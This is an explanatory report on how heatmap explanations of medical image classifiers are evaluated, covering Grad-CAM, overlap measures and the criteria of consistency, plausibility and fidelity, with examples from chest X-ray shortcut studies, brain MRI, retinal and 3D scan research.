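# Evaluating AI Explanations for Medical Images by Consistency, Plausibility, Fidelity and Usefulness

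## How heatmaps explain a model that reads medical images

Explainable AI in medical imaging is a set of techniques meant to show clinicians why a computer model read an X-ray, scan or photograph the way it did. The model is usually a neural network, a program with millions of numerical settings that training adjusts on labelled images, and nobody can tell its reasons from those settings. Developers therefore add an explanation to the output, most often a heatmap, which is an overlay that scores each region of the image by how much it supposedly mattered to the result. Explanations can also take the form of text, example images or altered images. Heatmaps are easy to make and look at, but it is much harder to judge whether a given heatmap is good, partly because people have meant different things by "good".

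### What the model puts out

An image classifier takes in the brightness of every pixel and returns a number, called the class score, for each possible answer. For a brain scan, the answers might be meningioma, glioma and pituitary tumour. A final step called the softmax usually turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1, by raising the constant *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become roughly 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. When one X-ray can show several findings at once, designers usually give each finding a separate probability instead. Detectors, the other common kind of model in this field, also draw boxes around suspected lesions.

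These probabilities are calibrated if they match how often the disease is present. For example, about 80% of the images assigned 0.8 should show the disease. In *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) tested calibration by training simple classifiers on top of the image-reading part of MedCLIP, a model that learned from chest X-rays and medical text. The classifiers ranked patients well, with an AUROC of 0.839 to 0.905 across three tasks. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen sick patient gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one, so guessing would give 0.5. But all three classifiers were miscalibrated. Even a perfectly calibrated probability also doesn't show where in the image the evidence lay.

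### Right answers from the wrong evidence

That gap matters because a model can rely on shortcuts. A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the data but is not a sign of the disease, such as a text marker that one hospital prints on its X-rays. The review *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) defines shortcut learning as relying on such a feature and failing when it disappears, reverses or moves to a new setting. It distinguishes this from a spurious correlation, which may exist in the data without the model using it, so finding one does not prove that the model relies on it.

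The best-known case dates from the pandemic, when researchers published many models that appeared to recognise COVID-19 on chest X-rays. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021) investigated what those models had learned. Their own department, the University of Washington's Allen School (2021), describes the danger that all the positive images came from one dataset and all the negative images from another. A model could then score well just by telling the two datasets apart.

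DeGrave and his co-authors trained networks using the published method. The networks still performed well on held-out images from the same data, but their accuracy fell by half on images from a second dataset, which stood in for a new hospital. Networks trained on the second dataset instead showed a similar drop on outside images, even though that dataset seemed safer because it came from a single region.

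The team then made heatmaps, which highlighted some areas in the lungs but also the letters that mark left and right, the corners of the image, and the diaphragm. This was a strong hint, but a heatmap can be wrong about the model, so the team edited the images to test what the models relied on. Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* reports that they swapped the written markers between a positive and a negative X-ray and found that the models' performance depended on the markers. They also used generative networks to make negative X-rays look positive and positive ones look negative, and the altered images typically fooled the models.

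COVID-19 was an unusually bad case because the disease was new and data were scarce, but older tasks have the same problem. Doctors treat a collapsed lung (pneumothorax) with a chest drain, so a drain on the X-ray predicts the label very well but is useless for finding untreated patients. Pedersen and colleagues cite work by Oakden-Rayner and colleagues in which a network reached an AUROC of 0.940 on images with drains and 0.770 on images without. Their own evidence on MedCLIP is weaker, because the AUROC gap was only 0.028 and the signs of a shortcut came from how the model's confidence rose in its later layers. They also found that automatic drain labels were wrong for three of the five images they checked by eye.

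A blunter approach is to remove the organ from the image. In *Mask of Truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025) trained networks to recognise five conditions on chest X-rays from PadChest, a large Spanish dataset, and then blacked out parts of the test images. For every condition, networks trained on full images did better with the lungs removed than with only the lungs visible. Some of this is legitimate, because an enlarged heart lies outside the lungs and fluid can collect at their edge. That is a weaker explanation for pneumonia, which is an infection of the lungs themselves. Networks trained and tested on images with a box covering the lungs still reached an AUROC of at least 0.74 for pneumonia, against 0.60 for a simple baseline that used only the patient's birth year, sex and the X-ray view.

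### Making a heatmap with Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM, short for gradient-weighted class activation mapping, is a standard way to make a heatmap. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) introduced the method for convolutional neural networks, which pass small filters over the image in layer after layer. Each filter produces a feature map, a grid of numbers recording how strongly one learned pattern appears at each place. Early layers respond to edges and corners, while later layers respond to whole parts of objects. Grad-CAM normally uses the last convolutional layer because its maps capture the highest-level patterns and still record where they appear. The fully connected layers that often follow lose this information about position.

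First the image goes through the network, and the software stores the feature maps of that last layer along with the class score. Next it computes a gradient for each cell of each feature map, meaning how much the class score would change if the number in that cell rose slightly. It then averages the gradients over each map, which gives every map a single weight:

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_i\sum_j \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A_{ij}^k}$$

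Here $c$ is the class to explain, such as "pneumonia", and $y^c$ is its score before the softmax. The letter $k$ numbers the feature maps, and $A_{ij}^k$ is the value of map $k$ in row $i$ and column $j$. The gradient for that cell is $\partial y^c/\partial A_{ij}^k$, and $Z$ is the number of cells in the map. The weight $\alpha_k^c$ is positive if more of pattern $k$ would raise the class score and negative if it would lower it.

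Finally the software multiplies each map by its weight, adds the maps together cell by cell, and sets negative totals to zero:

$$L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\right)$$

$L^c$ is the heatmap for class $c$, and ReLU is the function that leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero.

Suppose a toy network has two feature maps, each two by two cells. Map 1 has 3 and 2 in its top row and zeros below, and its gradients average 0.5. Map 2 has 2 at top right, 4 at bottom right and zeros elsewhere, and its gradients average −0.25. The top left cell of the heatmap is 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, and the top right is 0.5 × 2 − 0.25 × 2 = 0.5. The bottom right is −0.25 × 4 = −1, which becomes 0, and the bottom left is already 0. When the heatmap is stretched over the image, it is brightest at top left and fades to the right.

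Selvaraju and colleagues drop the negative values from Grad-CAM maps because they want only features that count in favour of the class. They found that maps without this step sometimes highlighted more than the object in question. But the step also removes evidence against a disease. For example, a sharp angle between diaphragm and ribs is evidence against fluid around the lung, and a Grad-CAM map for "fluid" would tend to leave that angle dark even if the model relied on it.

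The other choice is the heatmap's resolution. In the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used, the last feature maps measured 14 by 14 cells. In an image 224 pixels wide, each cell covers a square 16 pixels across, so a lesion ten pixels across is smaller than one cell. The smooth blobs in published figures come from interpolation between cells.

Gradient methods in the narrower sense skip the feature maps and measure how the class score responds to each pixel. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) used the size of that gradient as the pixel's score. Integrated Gradients, introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), adds up gradients along a straight path from a baseline, often a black image, to the real one. Occlusion methods cover one patch of the image at a time and record how the output changes, which requires no gradients.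 When Zeiler and Fergus (2013) slid a grey square across a photograph of a Pomeranian in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, the probability of "Pomeranian" dropped sharply once the square hid the dog's face. Occlusion is slow because the model must run again for each position of the square.

All of these procedures are separate from the model and are applied after it has been trained. *Self-eXplainable AI for Medical Image Analysis* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) notes that such explanations may therefore not match how the model reached its decision. Grad-CAM, for example, replaces everything after the chosen layer with a linear approximation and averages the gradient over each feature map, which discards differences between parts of the map.

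### Comparing two maps

Evaluating a heatmap mostly means comparing it with a reference mask, which is the region experts have outlined as the lesion, or with a second heatmap from a slightly changed image or a changed model.

The usual measure of overlap is intersection over union (IoU), the area two regions share divided by the total area they cover. Suppose the reference mask marks a lesion of 100 pixels, the heatmap highlights 150, and 50 pixels belong to both. Together the regions cover 100 + 150 − 50 = 200 pixels, so the IoU is 50/200 = 0.25. IoU ranges from 0 for regions that share no pixels to 1 for identical regions. It depends on size as well as position, so if the 150 highlighted pixels contained the entire lesion, the IoU would still be only 100/150, or about 0.67.

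A heatmap has graded scores and no edge, so computing IoU requires a threshold for which scores count as highlighted. Selvaraju and colleagues set this threshold at 15% of the map's maximum when they tested how well Grad-CAM located objects. A higher threshold shrinks the highlighted region and changes the result, even though the model and the heatmap stay the same.

The other two common measures use the graded scores directly. Mean squared error (MSE) is the average squared difference between two maps across all pixels, so 0 means the maps are identical. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares the average brightness, contrast and pattern of the maps patch by patch, and is 1 for identical maps.

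Intersection over union (IoU) and mean squared error (MSE) can disagree badly about how similar two heatmaps are. For example, two maps of 10,000 pixels might each have a score of 1 in a hot spot of 100 pixels and 0 everywhere else, with no overlap between the hot spots. The IoU of the hot spots is 0. The MSE is 200/10,000 = 0.02, which suggests near-perfect agreement because most pixels are 0 in both maps.

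### Why accuracy is not enough, and the four criteria

A model's accuracy does not show whether its heatmaps are trustworthy, because accuracy is calculated only by comparing the model's output with the correct label. Two explanation methods applied to the same model may produce quite different heatmaps, even though the model's accuracy is unchanged.

In *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026) trained two versions of a network on 3,064 brain tumour MRI slices from 233 patients and used Grad-CAM as the explanation method. For pituitary tumours, both versions were right more than 94% of the time, but the hottest pixel of the heatmap fell inside the tumour in fewer than 13% of cases.

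The networks may have used something other than the tumour, since earlier work had shown that non-tumour information in this dataset can reveal the tumour type. Or they may have used the tumour and Grad-CAM failed to show it. Neither accuracy nor overlap with the tumour outline can determine which explanation is right, so finding out requires testing the map against the model.

Lago, Zamzmi, Eich and Delfino, researchers at the US Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices, developed four criteria to separate such questions. They proposed the criteria in *Evaluating Explainability*, a preprint of June 2025, and published the journal version in January 2026 with a trial on synthetic mammograms and a scorecard for reporting results. The paper gives its authors' views and is not agency policy. They describe the criteria as simplifying earlier guidelines and Quantus, a software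 toolkit for testing explanations, while keeping human evaluation to a minimum.

Consistency is how little an explanation changes when the image changes in ways that should not matter. Plausibility is how well the explanation agrees with medical knowledge, which for a heatmap often means overlap with a lesion that experts have outlined. Fidelity is how well the explanation reflects what the model relied on. Usefulness is how much it improves the clinician's performance on the task.

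If a model relies on the text marker in a COVID-19 X-ray, a heatmap that highlights the marker has high fidelity but very low plausibility. The two properties therefore need separate names. Such a heatmap is especially valuable to a developer because it reveals the model's reliance on the marker.

Papers use different words for the same properties. "Robustness" and "stability" usually mean consistency, and "faithfulness" and "truthfulness" mean fidelity. Akter and colleagues use "localization" for a heatmap's overlap with an outlined lesion, which Lago and colleagues count under plausibility. From here on, this report uses "consistency" and "fidelity", even where a cited paper uses another term.

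## Consistency under small changes to the image

Two X-rays of one patient, taken a minute apart, show the same disease but differ slightly in noise and in the patient's position. If the model gives the same answer for both, a clinician would expect the two heatmaps to be similar. Consistency measures how similar they are. *Evaluating Explainability* lists noise, slight rotations and shifts among the changes to test. Evaluators change the image but not the model, then compare the heatmaps from before and after using a measure such as SSIM, MSE or IoU.

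### Three comparisons under one name

Other papers use "consistency" and its synonyms for comparisons that keep the image fixed and change the network. Some researchers retrain the same kind of network with new random starting values or a different selection of training images. Others switch to a different architecture (arrangement of layers). *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (Arun, Gaw and colleagues, 2020) calls agreement between retrained copies "repeatability" and agreement between architectures "reproducibility". But *Consistent explainable image quality assessment for medical imaging* (Ozer, Guler and colleagues, 2026) uses "consistency" for agreement between architectures. The definition in *Evaluating Explainability* covers only changes to the image.

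Retraining produces a second model, which can reach the same diagnosis from different evidence, so two different heatmaps may both be right. When only the image changes, the model stays the same, so it is easier to attribute an unstable heatmap to the explanation method, though this is not always fair.

### When the heatmap should move with the image

Lowering the X-ray dose makes an image noisier but leaves every organ where it was, so the heatmap should stay the same. Turning the image moves the organs, so the heatmap should turn with it. The first property is called invariance and the second equivariance. If $x$ is the image, $T$ the change and $E(x)$ the heatmap, they are:

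$$E(T(x)) = E(x) \quad \text{(invariance)}$$

$$E(T(x)) = T(E(x)) \quad \text{(equivariance)}$$

$E(T(x))$ is the heatmap of the changed image. $T(E(x))$ is the heatmap of the original image, with the same change then applied to the heatmap. A tester who compares the heatmap of a rotated image with the unrotated heatmap of the original will penalise a method for behaving correctly.

Crabbé and van der Schaar (2023), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Interpretability Methods through Explanation Invariance and Equivariance*, turned each equation into a score by averaging the similarity of its two sides over a set of changes. For example, suppose a square image is rotated by 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°, and the original heatmap has a single hot spot at top left. A method gets an equivariance score of 1 if the hot spot rotates with the image. If the hot spot stays at top left, the equivariance score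 is 1/4, because the two sides match only at 0°, but the invariance score is 1.

Crabbé and van der Schaar apply these scores only to models whose own output stays the same under the change. Even then, some explanation methods fail. In one of their examples, a model gave a picture of a T-shirt exactly the same probability before and after the change, but the heatmap did not change with the picture.

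Some of the mismatch comes from the heatmap's resolution. If each Grad-CAM cell is 16 pixels wide, shifting the image by 8 pixels moves the anatomy by half a cell, and the map can't reproduce that exactly. Rotation also pushes the corners of the image out of the frame, so a fair comparison leaves them out.

### The largest change in a neighbourhood

Averages can hide a rare but drastic change. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, therefore proposed max-sensitivity, the largest change in the heatmap that any sufficiently small change to the image can cause:

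$$\mathrm{SENS}_{\max}(x, r) = \max_{\|x'-x\| \le r} \|E(x') - E(x)\|$$

Here $x'$ is an altered copy of the image and $r$ is the largest alteration allowed. The double bars stand for distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences at every pixel.

A large change in the heatmap is more worrying if the change to the image was tiny. The local Lipschitz estimate, which Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018) proposed in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, therefore divides one by the other:

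$$\hat{L}(x) = \max_{\|x'-x\| \le r} \frac{\|E(x') - E(x)\|}{\|x' - x\|}$$

Suppose an image of four pixels has the heatmap (0.9, 0.1, 0, 0), and $r$ is 0.1. Brightening one pixel by 0.1 changes the heatmap to (0.6, 0.5, 0, 0), a move of √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5 and a ratio of 0.5/0.1 = 5. Brightening another pixel of the original image by 0.02 instead changes the heatmap to (0.9, 0.1, 0.2, 0), a move of 0.2 and a ratio of 0.2/0.02 = 10. If these are the only two copies tested, max-sensitivity is 0.5, from the larger brightness change, and the Lipschitz estimate is 10, from the smaller one.

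Yeh and colleagues prefer max-sensitivity because it stays finite as long as the heatmap's scores are bounded. The ratio may not stay finite, since gradient heatmaps can jump where a ReLU switches on or off. Both numbers come from a search through altered copies of the image, and they are too low if the search misses the worst copy.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola searched for the small change to a photograph of a bull mastiff that would most alter its gradient heatmap. The

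 changed copy they found looks nearly identical to the original and gets almost the same probability from the model, 0.7307 against 0.7308, but its heatmap is very different. A hospital scanner is unlikely to produce that exact change. However, some heatmaps also changed a lot when the researchers added ordinary random noise to images of handwritten digits.

Neither measure has a natural pass mark. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) also points out that max-sensitivity is hard to compare across explanation methods whose scores have different ranges. Multiplying every score in a heatmap by 100 multiplies its max-sensitivity by 100, even though the heatmap looks the same.

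*SMILE* (2026) reports max-sensitivity on chest CT scans for two widely used explanation methods and its own built-in explainer. LIME, which fits a simple model to the network's outputs on altered copies of the image, got 0.48. SHAP, which divides the output among image regions according to their average contribution, got 0.37, and the built-in explainer got 0.22. The ranking is fair only if all three methods produce scores on the same scale.

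### Noise, blur and logos in medical images

Most tests on medical images apply random changes and don't search for the worst one. In one such test, *CAMEO* (2026) compared Grad-CAM maps for 3,000 images of skin conditions before and after adding Gaussian noise too faint to see (standard deviation 0.01). The mean SSIM was 0.758. For 744 images (24.8%), it was below 0.7, which *CAMEO* counts as unstable.

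In *Beyond Accuracy*, Kanamugire and Djoumessi (2026) tested a wider range of changes on microscope images of single blood cells, which their networks classified as healthy or malaria-infected. They added Gaussian noise, black and white specks, or blur, each at six strengths. They then compared the Grad-CAM maps by Spearman rank correlation, which is 1 if two maps rank the pixels identically by importance and around 0 if the rankings are unrelated. The correlation stayed above 0.9 for mild changes and fell as the changes grew. At a noise level of 0.05, the map still highlighted the original region, though more faintly and broadly, but at 0.5 it highlighted a different region. Blur disrupted the maps less, and they attribute this to the parasite's coarse shape being preserved.

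SSIM responds to local contrast and pattern, whereas rank correlation depends only on the order of the scores, so the same pair of maps can score high on one and low on the other. The blood cells also sit in the middle of tightly cropped images, so a highlight has less room to move. For these reasons, the results don't show that Grad-CAM is stable on blood cells and unstable on skin.

*ConceptSMILE* (2026) describes a different change, adding a date or the logo of Britain's National Health Service to photographs of the retina. Its explanations mark named structures such as blood vessels and the optic disc, and are compared by the Jaccard index, another name for IoU. They are based on either MedSAM, a model that outlines structures in medical images, or a vision-language model. A single stability figure for either system would hide differences between the added marks or between the structures.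 With MedSAM, the vessel regions kept an overlap of 0.66 to 0.72 after the date was added but only 0.25 to 0.43 after the logo was. With the vision-language model, the vessel overlap under the logo reached 0.99 or 1.00 on two datasets, but the optic disc was less stable, generally between 0.43 and 0.67.

### Retrained networks and other architectures

In the best-documented test of retraining in this field, Sigut, Fumero and colleagues (*In-Depth Evaluation of Saliency Maps for Interpreting Convolutional Neural Network Decisions*, 2023) trained networks to recognise glaucoma, a disease of the optic nerve, in photographs of the back of the eye. They split 591 training images into five parts, called folds, and trained each of four architectures five times, leaving out a different fold each time. Of the resulting 20 models, any two with the same architecture shared three quarters of their training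 images.

The team then made heatmaps for 148 test images. They divided each image into seven sectors, six on the optic disc and one for the background, and recorded what share of the highlighted pixels fell in each. This gave each model a list of 7 × 148 = 1,036 numbers per explanation method, and the team compared these lists using Spearman correlation.

Median correlations between folds were mostly between 0 and 0.25 for VGG19 and InceptionV3. They were higher for ResNet50 and Xception, with some individual values above 0.5. Between different architectures, the average correlation was about 0.125. For comparison, the team correlated each trained network's maps with those of an untrained network with random weights, and got at most about 0.25. By this measure, two trained copies of VGG19 often agreed no better than a trained network and an untrained one.

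Sigut and colleagues do not conclude that the explanation methods are broken. If several parts of the eye carry the same information about glaucoma, two networks can learn to use different parts and perform equally well, so their maps should differ. The study can't distinguish this from faulty maps because it has no independent record of what each network relied on.

Agreement can also be high. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) reports on networks that predict how authentic non-medical images look. Across ten random starting points per architecture, Grad-CAM maps were highly consistent, and LIME maps had a mean pixel-by-pixel correlation of about 0.85. The glaucoma study also varied the training images and compared sectors instead of pixels, so the difference between the two results has several possible causes.

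The choice of explanation method can even change which architecture looks more stable. Elangovan and Ting (2026), in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, trained three networks to sort chest X-rays into five classes. They compared each network's heatmaps from an early stage of training, when most of its layers were still frozen, with those from a later stage, after they had unfrozen more layers. They used only the 2,430 test images that all three networks classified correctly at both stages. LayerCAM and Grad-CAM++ are both variants of Grad-CAM that weight the feature maps differently. The mean IoU between early and late maps was:

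| Network | LayerCAM | Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 0.777 | 0.643 |
| DenseNet201 | 0.699 | 0.690 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.383 |

InceptionV3 is the most stable network when measured with LayerCAM, and DenseNet201 when measured with Grad-CAM++. Only the top two places change, and ResNet50V2 comes last either way, although Elangovan and Ting call this a reversal. The networks also improved between the two stages, so their maps would be expected to change. Still, for COVID-19 images, comparing the same two versions of InceptionV3 gave an IoU of 0.720 with one method and 0.404 with the other. A consistency figure therefore means little unless it is reported with both the model and the explanation method.

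### A perfectly consistent map can be worthless

An explanation method that ignores the model and always highlights the centre of the image is useless, yet it gets the best possible consistency scores. Noise, dose and blur leave its heatmap unchanged, so its SSIM and IoU are 1 and its max-sensitivity and Lipschitz estimate are 0. Yeh and colleagues point out more generally that any constant explanation minimises max-sensitivity.

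Shifting the image would reveal a map that always highlights the centre, because the highlight would stay in place while the anatomy moved. Rotating the image about its centre would not reveal this if the highlight is round. A map with the same score everywhere would pass even the shift test.

Real heatmaps can also be stable but highlight the wrong part of the image. Besides the 744 unstable maps, *CAMEO* reports another 1,559 with more than 40% of their total score near the image border, away from the lesion. A noise test alone would not have detected these.

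Yeh and colleagues found that making a heatmap more stable does not always make it less informative. They used SmoothGrad, which adds noise to an image several times and averages the resulting heatmaps. On handwritten digits, this cut the max-sensitivity of plain gradient maps from 0.86 to 0.23. It also cut their infidelity, a measure of how badly a map predicts the model's response to larger perturbations, from 4.12 to 1.84. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), the real conflict is between describing the model at one exact image and describing it on average over nearby images. Moderate smoothing helps with the average, but extreme smoothing produces a map that hardly depends on the image and is close to the constant map.

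### When the heatmap ought to change

A perturbation may also change what the model relies on, which is a harder problem. The chest X-rays that Sourget and colleagues studied contained evidence about pneumonia both inside and outside the lungs. If noise hides the evidence in the lungs, a network might still predict pneumonia based on something else, and a heatmap with high fidelity should move. Similarly, if a model has learned to use the logo on the retinal photographs as a shortcut, a heatmap that shifts to the logo has revealed a fault in the model.

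Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola asked in 2018 whether a heatmap should be stable when the model isn't, and thought the answer depends on what the heatmap is for. A developer looking for bugs needs to see every influence on the output, including erratic ones. Someone who wants to learn about the disease as well as the model needs to see the features that the model uses consistently across similar images, so their heatmap may have to be more stable than the model.

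Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, proposed judging the change in the heatmap against the change in the model. They count only altered copies that keep the same predicted class, and then calculate:

$$\max_{x'} \frac{\left\| \dfrac{E(x) - E(x')}{E(x)} \right\|}{\max(\|h(x) - h(x')\|,\ \epsilon)}$$

The numerator is the relative change in the heatmap. In the denominator, $h$ is the model's list of class scores before the softmax, and $\epsilon$ is a small number that prevents division by zero. If the heatmap changes by 50% while the class scores change by 0.1, the ratio is 5, which suggests an unstable explanation method. If the scores change by 2, the ratio is only 0.25, because the model's output changed as well.

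A second version uses the network's internal representation, the numbers in one of its hidden layers, instead of the class scores. Agarwal and colleagues added it because a network can reach the same answer through different internal computations. In a toy example, they found altered points that kept their predicted class even though their internal representations had moved close to those of the other class.

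The malaria study illustrates why "the output stayed the same" is too vague. Kanamugire and Djoumessi write that the stability of the heatmaps closely followed the model's confidence, but also that the heatmaps degraded while accuracy often held up. Both can be true because confidence fell faster than accuracy. For example, the model's predicted probability that a cell is infected might fall from 99% to 60%, and the prediction would still count as correct. A tester who checked only the predicted class would conclude that the heatmap alone had changed, and would miss the change in the model's probability.

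Agarwal and colleagues tested this approach on tables of credit, criminal justice and income data, not on images. The formula divides by the original heatmap, so it needs adjusting for Grad-CAM maps, which contain many exact zeros. A large change in the model can also make almost any change in the map look acceptable, even if the explanation method is erratic, so it is safer to report the two changes side by side than to publish only their ratio. The score excludes images on which the predicted class flips, but these still matter to the clinician, so evaluators should report how many there were.

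### Which changes are small in a clinic

Max-sensitivity treats a change to an image as small if the total change in pixel values is small, which can be a poor guide to its medical importance. In an image of 224 by 224 pixels with brightness from 0 to 1, Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 is invisible, but over 50,176 pixels it adds up to a Euclidean distance of about 0.01 × 224 = 2.24. Erasing a faint lesion of ten by ten pixels that was 0.1 brighter than its surroundings gives a distance of only √(100 × 0.1²) = 1. A neighbourhood wide enough to include the invisible noise therefore also includes the image without the lesion, where the heatmap ought to change.

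A better rule is to allow changes that occur in practice and would not alter an expert's diagnosis. For skin images, Shakir, Al-Imareen and colleagues (2026) point to differences in lighting, resolution, background and camera in *Reliability-Audited Explainable AI*. They warn that a heatmap can vary greatly under these differences even if it stays inside the lesion. A tester should fix the list of changes in advance, so that nobody can choose only those that leave the heatmap stable.

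What counts as a small change depends on the task. A lower X-ray dose qualifies only if a radiologist can still see the finding, and a faint nodule will disappear in the noise before a large tumour does. Tilts of a few degrees are routine when positioning a patient, unlike the 50-degree rotation used in one test in *Evaluating Explainability*.

A change of scanner or camera is the hardest change to classify, because the model's output may change even though the patient's diagnosis doesn't. Shakir and colleagues trained a classifier mainly on images from dermatoscopes, the magnifying instruments that skin specialists use, and tested it on smartphone photographs. Its macro-F1, a score from 0 to 100% that reflects both missed cases and false alarms, averaged over the diagnoses, fell from 74.27% to 54.92%. The patients were different too, so the camera may not explain the whole drop. Testing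 how a new device affects the heatmaps would require images of the same patients from both devices, along with the model's output for each image.

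## Plausibility as agreement with medical knowledge

Plausibility tests compare a heatmap with what doctors know about the disease. For a model that detects pneumonia, *Evaluating Explainability* counts a heatmap as plausible if it highlights the areas of the lungs where a radiologist would expect to see signs of the infection. Consistency tests can be run without knowing where the disease is, because they compare one heatmap with another.

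"Plausibility" has two meanings in the literature. Engineers usually use it for a measure of how much a heatmap overlaps a reference mask, while other writers use it for a person's judgement that the explanation makes sense. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), a paper on models that process text, defines plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people. *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022) adds that it depends on the user's knowledge and biases. The review *Unifying VXAI* (2025) connects the two meanings by treating overlap measures as tests of whether an explanation resembles what a person would expect.

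But a map can do well on one meaning of plausibility and badly on the other. A smooth blob over the right lung may satisfy a busy clinician even if it misses the nodule by two centimetres, while a speckled map with most of its heat inside the nodule may look like noise. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) points out that the prior knowledge used for comparison is independent of the model, so neither meaning involves the model.

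### Three measures of the same heatmap

Besides IoU, researchers use two other measures of overlap. The pointing game takes the hottest pixel of each heatmap and counts a hit if it lies inside the reference mask. The score is the share of images with a hit. Relevance mass accuracy is the share of the map's total heat that falls inside the mask:

$$\mathrm{RMA} = \frac{\sum_{i \in M} S_i}{\sum_i S_i}$$

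Here $S_i$ is the heatmap score at pixel $i$ and $M$ is the set of pixels in the mask. Negative scores would distort the sum, so evaluators usually set them to zero first. Some papers call the same quantity "feature portion" or "attribution mass".

The same heatmap can be a failure, a modest success or a good match, depending on the measure and the threshold. Suppose an image has 100 squares and the lesion covers two of them. The heatmap gives each lesion square a score of 6, one square elsewhere a score of 11, and the other 97 squares a score of 1. The pointing game records a miss, because the highest-scoring square is outside the lesion. The scores add up to 120, and the lesion squares account for 12 of that, so relevance mass accuracy is 10%. If the threshold for IoU is half the maximum score, the two lesion squares and one other count as highlighted, and the IoU is 2/3. If the threshold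 is 5% of the maximum, every square counts and the IoU is 0.02.

Relevance mass accuracy needs no threshold, but it doesn't penalise a map for missing most of the lesion, so a map with all its heat on one lesion pixel gets a perfect score. Jin, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Guidelines and Evaluation of Clinical Explainable AI in Medical Image Analysis*, chose it over IoU partly because this leniency lets evaluators use a rough box instead of an exact outline. However, enlarging the box can raise the score but never lower it.

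### Allowing for the size of the lesion

The chance level for relevance mass accuracy is the share of the image that the region of interest fills, because a map that spreads its heat evenly puts that share of its heat inside the region. If a lesion fills 2% of the image and receives 10% of the heat, the score looks poor but is five times chance. If an enlarged heart fills 25% of an X-ray and receives 30% of the heat, the score is three times as high but only 1.2 times chance.

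Dividing by the lesion's share of the area has its own bias, because the ratio can reach 50 for the small lesion but only 4 for the heart. It is therefore best to report the shares of heat and area side by side.

The same chance level applies to the pointing game if the hottest pixel is equally likely to fall anywhere. Akter and colleagues' hit rate for pituitary tumours was under 13%. If those tumours filled 2% of the image on average, a rate of 12% would be six times chance, but a clinician would find such maps useless for locating tumours.

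An evenly spread map is also a weak baseline, because a map that always highlights the centre would beat it on the tightly cropped blood cells of the malaria study. A stricter test is to score one patient's heatmap against another patient's mask. If the score barely drops, the overlap comes from where lesions usually are.

The heatmap's resolution also limits the score for small lesions. Suppose a lesion of 10 by 10 pixels lies entirely within one Grad-CAM cell of 16 by 16 pixels, and all the heat is spread evenly over that cell. Relevance mass accuracy is then 100/256, or 0.39, even though the heat is in the best cell available. Smoothing the map would normally spread the heat further.

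### What tests on medical images found

CheXlocalize, an early large benchmark published by Saporta and colleagues in 2022, compared seven explanation methods with radiologists' outlines of ten findings on chest X-rays. A separate group of radiologists outlined the same findings to provide a human score for comparison. Grad-CAM generally located the findings best, but all seven methods did worse than the radiologists, especially on findings that were small or had complicated shapes. The benchmark covered convolutional networks and is now mainly of historical interest, but comparing explanation methods with radiologists is still a good idea.

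The mammogram trial in *Evaluating Explainability* used 150 synthetic mammograms, half of them containing one lesion at an exactly known position, so it needed no human outlines. It compared two explanation methods on the same lesion detector. Ablation CAM switches off parts of the network and records how the output changes, while Eigen CAM extracts the main pattern in the feature maps. Ablation CAM's explanations overlapped the lesions considerably more than Eigen CAM's. Lago and his co-authors attribute this to Eigen CAM showing broad patterns across the image, which may not single out a small lesion.

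Three-dimensional scans are harder, because the map must find the right slice as well as the right place within it. Müller-Franzes, Khader and colleagues (2025), in *Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images*, compared two systems on breast MRI, chest CT and knee MRI. One was a 3D ResNet explained by Grad-CAM. The other was a transformer, a network that weights the parts of its input by relevance as it runs, and these attention weights served as its heatmap. A radiologist with five years' experience, who did not know which system had made each map, judged 50 maps per system from each dataset. The radiologist decided whether each map highlighted a slice containing the lesion and whether it pointed to the lesion's core:

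| Scans | ResNet: right slice | ResNet: core | Transformer: right slice | Transformer: core |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast MRI | 23 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 40 of 50 | 26 of 50 |
| Chest CT | 14 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 49 of 50 | 28 of 50 |
| Knee MRI | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 47 of 50 | 3 of 50 |
| Total | 37 of 150 | 0 of 150 | 136 of 150 | 57 of 150 |

The ResNet classified the breast scans reasonably well, with an AUROC of 0.91 against the transformer's 0.94, yet none of its maps highlighted the core of a tumour. On the knee scans its AUROC was only 0.69, so some of those maps may be implausible because the model had learned little. The study changed the network and the explanation method together, so it can't show which of them made the difference. It also relied on one radiologist's ratings, which Müller-Franzes and colleagues acknowledge are subjective. They explain that outlining every lesion to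 calculate IoU was not feasible.

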